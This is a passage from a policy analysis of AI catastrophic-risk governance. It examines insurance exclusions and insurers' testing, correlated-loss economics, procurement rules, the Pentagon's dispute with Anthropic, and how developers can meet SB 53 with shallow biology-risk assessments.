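| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work |

The CG 40 47 exclusion defines generative AI as any trained machine-learning system that can create content, such as text, images or code, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad enough that a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project, even if people did the rest of the work. Most claims against a builder have nothing to do with AI, but for a frontier developer, the same form would exclude nearly every injury claim involving its main product.

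The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for other policies, including directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from personal liability. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, the definition would include an ordinary spam filter. The law firm expects policyholders to fight such readings in court, where judges generally interpret exclusions narrowly.

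#### How many policies contain them?

Nobody seems to know what insurers demand or what they refuse to cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusion filings by the end of July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. The filings came from 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of them were in force. An insurer that files in many states may account for dozens of records.

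A filing in force allows an insurer to use the wording, but the insurer may never attach it to a policy. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), offers only filings as evidence, which is not enough to support its headline. It names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April. But an AIG spokesman said that the company adopts ISO's forms automatically, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. AI Central's *The coverage gap* says that AIG also told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

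Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, written after the October filing, still describes the rollout as limited. However, Haven Safety AI, which sells software to companies worried about this problem, says in *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026) that several major insurers have begun attaching the exclusions when customers renew. It names none of them.

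#### Marsh's objection

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage arm, warned them in a letter that Marsh would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. He argued mainly that AI will contribute to many ordinary accidents and that nobody will be able to separate its role from the other causes. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, predicted "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

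Marsh represents the businesses that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. Its argument is convincing for the builder with one AI estimate. It is weaker for a frontier developer, because the AI's role would be obvious in a claim that a model helped someone poison a water supply. Studer accepts in the letter that autonomous agents create "genuinely novel exposures", and Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for them.

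Keeping AI in ordinary policies also does little for safety if insurers never consider the risk, because they won't test for it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it by name. Exclusions could lead to better testing if insurers sold the cover back separately, after an inspection. Cyber insurance developed roughly like this, but separate cyber policies were already available when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard wording. For AI, Rosanes reports that no state-approved product yet replaces the cover that the exclusions remove.

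A company that loses cover may also seek protection from its supplier. Hunton suggests that businesses ask AI vendors for indemnities (promises to pay the customer's losses) or require them to carry insurance. If enough large customers did this, the exclusions in customers' policies would cost developers money.

### What can a company buy, and what do insurers test?

Munich Re sells AI cover with a limit of $50 million. Smaller specialists also sell AI cover, including Armilla AI and Testudo, a British company affiliated with the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo tracks American lawsuits over generative AI. A study by the broker Gallagher used Testudo's data and found that patent infringement made up 11.9% of cases and copyright infringement 11.2%. Such records can help an insurer price cover for copyright claims, but they don't show how often a model helps someone make a virus.

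The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has published the most about its tests. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, founded it with two colleagues. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC arranges policies through large insurers for companies that meet its safety standard, as The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) explains.

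That standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents and has about 50 requirements. AIUC audits a product, has testers attack it and ties the insurance to the results. In February 2026 it announced a policy for the agents of ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company. TBPN Digest (2026) says the policy covers financial losses from made-up answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice. These problems stop banks from letting agents talk to their customers.

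AIUC-1 addresses severe misuse. *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a product page from the compliance software vendor Aguardic, describes two relevant requirements, F001 and F002.

| Check | What it examines | CBRN test? | Loss-of-control test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations behind many AI policies | How often a system makes errors | None described | None described |
| AIUC-1, F001 | Whether a product blocks help with malware and cyberattacks | No | No |
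| AIUC-1, F002 | Whether a product blocks CBRN instructions and plans for mass harm | A check of safeguards, not of capability | No |

F002 comes closest to the tests that the EU's code requires, but it is narrower. A company that sells a customer-service agent could pass by filtering out questions about nerve agents. The underlying model might still be able to help a novice make one, and an attacker could reach it through another product. A human uplift trial would measure that ability, but none of these descriptions mentions one, or any test of whether a model resists correction or hides its behaviour.

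Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* praises AIUC's approach but acknowledges that insurers still lack sophisticated risk models for frontier systems, so they can't reward good behaviour effectively. AIUC is among several organisations trying to build such models.

The wording of specialist policies could also exclude frontier developers. Hunton says some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, which would fit a hiring tool better than a general-purpose model with millions of users. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Developers can't fully explain any frontier model, so an insurer could use that clause to refuse most of their claims.

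### How does the cover compare with the possible losses?

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The company was also considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investors' money to pay claims itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. In a $10 billion disaster, the $300 million would pay for 3% of the losses, and Munich Re's $50 million would pay for 0.5%. At October's rate of sales, Anthropic took in $50 million about every five and a half hours.

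Insurers offer less cover than the largest AI companies want to buy. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told The Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Anthropic said much the same to investors in the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026. It warned that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", and said that it might be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to extracts in the National Law Review. The warning applied both to misuse by outsiders and to the models' own behaviour. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the passage doesn't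 prove that Anthropic tried and failed to get a policy.

Anthropic has over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it hardly needs a $50 million policy to pay a claim. Such a policy is more useful as a signal that an outsider examined the company and was willing to risk money on the result. But if the outsider examined only how often the model gets facts wrong, investors and regulators learn nothing from the policy about weapons risks.

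### Why can't insurers simply cover more?

Insurers are more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once than of a single large loss, according to AI Central. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company.

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually face about ten claims a year, and a year with more than 20 claims will occur less than once in 500 years. With $200 million available, it can almost always pay.

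Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a single flaw harms them all. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money the insurer must have available | $200 million | $10 billion |
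| Cost of keeping it available, at an assumed 5% a year | $10 million | $500 million |
| Premium per company, before other expenses | $110,000 | $600,000 |

This is *correlated loss*, and it makes the same average risk more than five times as expensive to insure. It also helps explain why an insurer may prefer an exclusion to an inspection. If better testing halved the chance of the flaw, expected claims would fall by $50 million, but the insurer would still need $10 billion for the bad year. An exclusion removes both the claims and the need for that reserve. Inspection is a real alternative only if it makes the flaw so unlikely that the insurer can safely hold much less in reserve.

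A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could lead to claims under several types of insurance. One cyberattack might lead to claims from hospitals, their suppliers and injured patients, and then to a lawsuit against the developer. An insurer with customers in every group would pay several times for the same event.

### Would insurance make developers careless?

The standard objection to insuring a dangerous activity is *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Suppose $5 million of testing and safeguards lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. A small developer that could pay at most $300 million after the disaster saves $3 million in expected losses by doing the work. If it buys a $300 million policy at a fixed price, it saves nothing, so insurance further weakens its incentive to do the work.

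Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, replies that insurance can still reduce harm where companies already take too little care. An insurer isn't racing to release a model, so it has less reason to cut corners. It also benefits from safety research that helps all its customers, whereas a developer that pays for such research shares the benefit with its competitors. Trout did this research before he joined AIUC, but the company would gain if governments accepted his argument.

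His reply works only if the policy limit is high enough to make the insurer responsible for more of the harm than the developer could have paid. In the example, an insurer with a $300 million policy reduces its expected claims by only $3 million if the developer does the $5 million of work, so it has no financial reason to insist on it. With a $1 billion policy, the insurer saves $10 million and should insist.

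This is hard to arrange for the richest developers. Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion disaster itself, so a policy would put more money at stake only in disasters larger than the company's own resources, which no insurer has the capacity to cover. An insurer's inspections could still help such a company if they found dangers that its own staff had missed or played down.

Insurers may also reduce their claims in ways that don't make their customers safer. Trout describes cases in which cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report might have proved negligence. This saved the insurer money but left the company knowing less about how to prevent the next attack. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose article Trout is answering, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies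 safer. Trout agrees that they won't without legal changes. He wants disclosure rules, which make incidents harder to hide, and liability without proof of negligence, so that insurers worry more about accidents than about what a court can prove.

Trout is more optimistic about pricing. A new technology has no accident record, but testers can attack an AI system cheaply, which nobody could do to a nuclear reactor. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. Trout says this was roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. That suggests insurers can price a rare disaster once they study it. But a developer may replace its AI model within months, whereas a reactor design changes little over decades.

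### Compulsory insurance and a public backstop

Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to carry insurance, so a company that dislikes an insurer's tests can go without insurance or insure itself through a *captive*, an insurance company it owns. Trout says that Google and Microsoft already use captives. A captive can set aside money for claims, but it depends too much on its owner to be much of a check on the owner's conduct.

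Trout would prefer developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. Each developer would pay according to its risk and the scale of its activity, and no single company would control the board. If developers refused, the government could make cover for catastrophic risk compulsory and require insurers to offer it through a joint company. American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer, which inspect plants and rate their safety.

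The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 also provides a legal framework for nuclear losses too big for one insurer. In its current form, the Act requires the operator of a large commercial reactor to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy pays, every such operator has to contribute, including those not involved in the accident. The Act also caps the industry's total liability and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any damage above the cap.

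An AI version might require five developers each to buy $500 million of private cover and to promise to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any of them. Victims could then collect up to $50.5 billion. If a developer thought a careless competitor had a 1% chance each year of causing such a disaster, its expected cost would be $100 million a year. That would give it a strong reason to demand that the competitor run proper CBRN and loss-of-control tests, and to help pay for inspectors.

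The liability cap is the most doubtful part to copy. A cap changes little for a company that would go bankrupt long before reaching it, but Anthropic could pay for most or all of a $100 billion disaster today. Under the five-company scheme, with liability capped at what the scheme could pay, Anthropic's own policy and contribution would total $10.5 billion, so it would have less reason to prevent the disaster than it has now. Congress could keep the shared contributions and leave out the cap, although developers would probably resist. The scheme's full $50.5 billion would cover only about 0.5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

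Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have asked the federal government to provide a backstop. The government did this for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major building projects stalled because lenders required the cover. The government responded by providing cover or reinsurance at subsidised rates.

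A subsidised backstop for AI would bring back moral hazard in a stronger form, because taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would pay less than the full cost of their cover. The government could limit this by charging each developer according to its risk and refusing to cover any model that had not passed specified tests. It would then have to choose the tests, and insurers could offer little guidance on testing for weapons or loss of control.

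## Do government contracts require dangerous-capability tests?

A government can refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested for its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. American federal agencies buy AI under several sets of rules, but none appears to require such a test. The rules mostly concern data security, accuracy and political neutrality. The largest developers let the government test their models for dangerous capabilities, but under separate, voluntary agreements.

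### When does a purchase condition change behaviour?

A company that rejects a purchase condition pays no fine and only loses the sale. It therefore gains by accepting the condition when

*m* × *R* > *C*

*R* is the revenue that depends on the contract, *m* is the share left after the cost of serving the customer, and *C* is the extra cost of meeting the condition.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. If a contract of that size required the high-case budget for testing and security, the developer would spend $59 million more per release than in the low case. A developer that earned the full $200 million and kept 45% of it would have $90 million, enough to cover the extra cost of one release but not two.

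Some conditions cost a large company more than a small one because they affect the model that all its customers use. If a condition would cut total revenue by 1%, by delaying a release or making a product less attractive, the contract has to bring in more than about 1% of revenue to be worth having. At October's rate of sales, $200 million was about 0.25% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

A buyer with several good suppliers can easily turn one down, and a supplier that accepts a testing requirement can take business from one that refuses. If only one model is good enough for the job, the buyer's threat to walk away is less believable because the buyer would suffer too.

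A contract condition also protects more people if it applies to the underlying model. A developer that has to run a human uplift trial and adopt safeguards that match the result may well use those safeguards for everyone. If the agency only requires its own chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, the developer can add a filter for that agency and leave its other products unchanged.

### What do the purchasing rules require?

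The table covers the main American rules and their European and British equivalents. "Security" means protecting data and systems from intruders. The last column covers what the model could help an attacker do.

| Rule | Security | Accuracy | Political neutrality | CBRN or cyber-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on federal use of AI | Partly | Yes, for high-impact uses | No | No |
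| M-25-22, on buying AI | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| M-26-04, on "unbiased" AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| General Services Administration clause | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, but the government may test for "safety" |
| FedRAMP cloud authorisation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| California's purchasing guidelines | Partly | Partly | No | No |
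| EU model contract clauses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK guidance | Yes | Partly | No | No |

#### The White House memoranda

The first three rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies spend and manage money. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), governs how agencies use AI and tells them to use it to improve their services. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and must stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

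The memo also requires testing before a high-impact system goes into use, but the purpose is to check whether the system does its job. For example, an agency might measure how often a benefits system wrongly rejects claimants. The model behind that system could pass the test and still be able to help a novice make a virus.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers purchases and calls for "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities in a timely and cost-effective manner". According to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, the memo mainly addresses competition, cost, privacy, intellectual property and the risk of *lock-in*, where a buyer can't easily change supplier. Avoiding lock-in could indirectly help with safety, because an agency that can switch models is better able to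 insist on conditions.

The third memo, M-26-04, shows that the government is willing to require measurements from vendors before it buys. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" in government. Vendors that want federal contracts have to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

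OMB could have used the same method for biological or cyber risk, by telling vendors to report the results of specified tests. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny, and a requirement to report these tests would have had the same weaknesses.

#### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published draft contract terms in March 2026 that would have banned AI components from non-US companies. Industry objected, and GSA dropped the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. It applies to government purchases of products in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into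 or comes out of the model.

Most of the clause protects that data. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a contractor may not train models on government data without permission and must keep it separate from other customers' data. The contractor has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect the data, and must then send daily updates until it resolves the problem. It must also give the government reasonable means to oversee the system, intervene and trace what the system did.

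The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it may suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

These rules come closest to requiring a dangerous-capability test with the word "safety", which seems broad enough to let an agency put CBRN questions to a model it is buying. But they don't require the government to run such a test or the developer to pay for its own. An automated assessment also couldn't include a human uplift trial. And if the agency tested only the version on sale, with its safeguards on, it might see little more than refusals.

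The clause applies to particular purchases, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors to check each order separately. It adds that a contractor may be responsible for meeting the terms even if another company controls the model. If GSA added a weapons-capability test to the clause, the duty could fall on a reseller that had no access to a version of the model without safeguards. The reseller would then need the developer's help, which a small company might not be able to insist on.

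#### Cloud, defence and state rules

The GSA clause generally requires contractors to keep government data on agreed premises or on services authorised under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP checks how well a cloud service protects federal data, for example through encryption and access controls. Companies will pay to get this authorisation because they can't sell most cloud services to federal agencies without it. But FedRAMP doesn't measure what a model hosted on the service could help a criminal do.

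The defence authorisation act for 2026, one of the yearly laws that set Pentagon policy, required the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, to address threats such as tampering and theft. The act also set up a team to develop a way of assessing AI models. That team could recommend CBRN or hacking tests, but the act itself doesn't make contracts depend on them.

California began writing purchasing guidelines after Governor Newsom issued an order on generative AI in 2023. Officials assess the risk of each planned use, and vendors disclose whether their products contain generative AI. As with the federal memos, the assessment covers how the state will use the system.

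#### Europe and the UK

The EU's model contract clauses for AI are optional. The version for high-risk systems follows the AI Act's rules for such systems, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. European buyers have less need for a dangerous-capability clause because Article 55 of the Act already requires developers to evaluate the most capable models. A public buyer could still help enforce that duty by asking for evidence of compliance before signing.

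British guidance advises public buyers to consider data quality, security and bias, and to avoid depending on one supplier. Buyers may also ask bidders to disclose how they use AI. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models separately, and the guidance doesn't make a contract depend on the results of those tests.

### Do any contracts depend on the government's own tests?

A small centre in the Commerce Department, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, tests frontier models for the US government. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so all five major American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

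By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Its main subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, so testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that they couldn't share with a private evaluator.

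These tests resemble those in the EU's code much more closely than anything in the purchasing rules does. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI says any improvements developers make afterwards are also voluntary. No public rule or contract appears to make a sale depend on signing an agreement, taking a test or getting a good result.

Anthropic's experience suggests that testing and purchasing are largely separate. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's agreement with the centre continued after the Pentagon banned its products. Cooperating with the testers didn't protect Anthropic's defence business, and a developer that refused to cooperate could apparently still bid for federal work.

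Testing and purchasing may become more closely linked. CAISI partnered with GSA in March 2026 to establish ways of evaluating AI systems, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The partnership could supply tests for GSA to use under its new right to assess models for safety. In August the White House also finalised a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The White House still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so companies could hardly prepare bids around it.

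The centre would also need more money before agencies could rely on it. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. At the high-case budget's figure of $1.5 million each, $10 million would pay for six outside evaluations a year. If agencies couldn't buy a model until the centre had tested it, they might wait a long time.

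The centre's independence is in doubt as well. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence. Political pressure would matter more if the centre's results decided who won contracts, because a company out of favour could lose sales through a biased test.

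### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the largest public dispute over AI purchasing so far, Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the Pentagon would accept. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for every lawful purpose.

Talks broke down in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He said the company accepted that the military made operational decisions and wanted only two broad exceptions.

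On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a *supply chain risk*, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The order required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose much more than its own contract.

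#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, each with its own route for challenges.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it publicly and had given it no proper chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as saying that the Defense Department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could decline to buy Claude, but it couldn't impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for saying things it disliked.

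Lin also doubted that the government saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to supply its technology. The government had also continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. If officials thought Claude was hard to replace, refusing to buy it would have been a weak threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers purchasing. The majority held that a designation under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude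 to refuse work that the department considered lawful and necessary.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court required little technical proof to uphold the designation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

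The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, although the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

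#### What the dispute means for safeguards

Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed that figure. If it is roughly right, Anthropic lost far more by keeping two restrictions than any developer is known to have lost under federal purchasing rules for testing too little.

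The restrictions limited what the military itself could do, so the case doesn't show that the Pentagon objects to safeguards against terrorists. But the appeals court's reasoning might extend to those safeguards, because any developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests decides what the model will not do, and every developer can influence a model it trains. For example, a biology classifier might block a military laboratory's request for help with lawful research on defending against a virus. After this ruling, the developer has more reason to offer the military a version with fewer safeguards.

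Like the Pentagon, GSA sought fewer limits. Its March draft would have required an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026).

The dispute also shows that a very large buyer can fail to get the terms it wants. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and investors still bought its shares in November. A company that would give up billions to keep a safeguard might also give up a contract to avoid a test it considered pointless or too expensive.

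### Should governments use contracts to require testing?

One advantage of procurement is speed. GSA's clause went from first draft to binding term in about seven months, without a vote in Congress. An agency can also act before anyone is hurt and without proving that a developer broke the law. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes OMB's memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles about AI into procedures that officials can carry out.

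A government also has more reason than most customers to pay for these tests, because it would have to respond to the outbreak if a model helped someone release a virus. It might therefore accept a higher price for a well-tested model. Private buyers could then copy the government's contract terms, much as some may start requiring AI vendors to carry insurance.

If an agency bought only from companies that let CAISI test each new frontier model before release, the five major developers would have little extra work to do today, because they all already have testing agreements. But a developer that later wanted to withdraw from its agreement so it could release a model sooner would have to give up federal sales. Other customers would benefit too, because the test would cover the underlying model.

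One argument against relying on procurement is that the contracts are too small. Federal work can matter a great deal to a small developer, but $200 million is too little to make a company like Anthropic delay a flagship model. A testing condition would have more force if it applied to every agency and contractor, as the Pentagon's ban shows on a smaller scale. But it wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't sell to the government, however dangerous its models are.

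Agencies also buy AI to do a job, and they sometimes want the abilities that make a model dangerous. A model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws worries the officials who defend hospitals but is valuable to those who run military cyber operations. For example, the government was interested in Mythos even while it was treating Anthropic as a security risk. A military buyer choosing between two equally capable models may prefer the one with fewer safeguards.

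Purchasing rules are also easy to reverse. The Biden administration issued its memo on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about a year later. A developer that expects a testing condition to disappear after the next election has less reason to hire permanent testing staff.

Procurement looks better suited to keeping developers in a testing scheme they have already joined than to making them pay for much more demanding tests. Agencies could make CAISSI's agreements a condition of sale, but they would first have to fund the centre properly and protect its findings from political pressure.

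## Can a developer comply on paper without testing well?

SB 53 lets a developer decide how demanding its tests are, so a developer that promises little can probably comply while missing much of what its model can do. The EU's code of practice rules out more shortcuts, though it still relies heavily on what the company reports.

### One biology assessment, written twice

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to assess biological risk "using appropriate methods" and to add safeguards if a model gives novices "significant uplift". The company could publish this summary:

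> We assessed biological risk under our framework using automated tests, and two external experts examined the model. It did not reach our threshold for significant uplift. We consider the risk acceptable with current safeguards.

Or it could do much more work and publish this:

> We tested a copy of the release model without refusal training. It answered 78% of 300 unpublished laboratory questions correctly. In an eight-week trial, 10 of 80 novices with the model completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 80 without it. That result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fivefold increase, so we treated our threshold as crossed and added a classifier. Two outside teams attacked the classifier for 20 business days and got past it in 3 of 1,000 attempts. We attach their reports.

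The table shows the choices behind each version. The costs are based on the same assumptions as the earlier budget for one release and exclude the company's own staff and computing.

| Choice | Minimal version | Substantive version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Significant uplift", which managers interpret after seeing the results | A doubling of novices' success, which the trial has to rule out |
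| Method | 50 multiple-choice questions, asked once | 300 questions, asked ten times each, and a trial with 160 novices |
| Effort to draw out the model's ability | Refusals count as wrong answers | Safeguards off, and engineers fix faults that lower the score |
| Model tested | A version from six weeks before the end of training | The release version |
| Published detail | The verdict | Scores, sample sizes and uncertainty |
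| Outside evaluators | Two biologists use the ordinary chatbot for a day | Two teams have full access for 20 business days |
| Cost of experts, novices and outside teams | $3,000 | $5.4 million |

The shortcuts add up. Suppose that, with safeguards off, the finished model would answer 80% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the early version would answer 70%. If the early version refuses 40% of the questions, it scores 42%. Managers could then set the threshold for significant uplift at 50%.

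Every sentence in the first summary would still be true. It discloses an assessment, its result and the involvement of outsiders, which is roughly what SB 53 requires of the published report. California's Attorney General could argue that "two external experts" is too vague a description of one day's work, but would first have to learn how long the experts had worked.

The minimal version would fail under the EU's code because the testers never had access to a model with few safeguards. But a signatory could still use a question set instead of a human trial.

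A company can start its framework from a free template that METR (2025) has released, which is based mainly on the EU's code and includes example wording and placeholders to fill in. This helps small developers with few lawyers, but it also means that a regulator can learn little from a well-written framework about how well the company tests.

### How do published frameworks and reports compare?

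Independent graders have mostly given companies' safety frameworks low marks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, but a company that matched the best score on each criterion would have received 54%.

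In SaferAI's December 2025 study, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. The scores measure what companies promised, so a company with a poor document might still test well. The study also came out just before SB 53 took effect.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the top grade for risk assessment, also a C+.

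According to the reviewers, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they examined. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had already been using the model widely.

The *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute's previous edition, from December, had already found that companies' practices fell short of the EU's code. Anthropic's overall grade was the same in both editions and OpenAI's fell slightly, so the first five months of SB 53 brought no obvious improvement at these two leading companies. But the grades depend on the experts' judgement and on what companies disclose, so a developer that ran excellent tests and didn't disclose them would get a bad grade.

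#### Changes that companies don't point out

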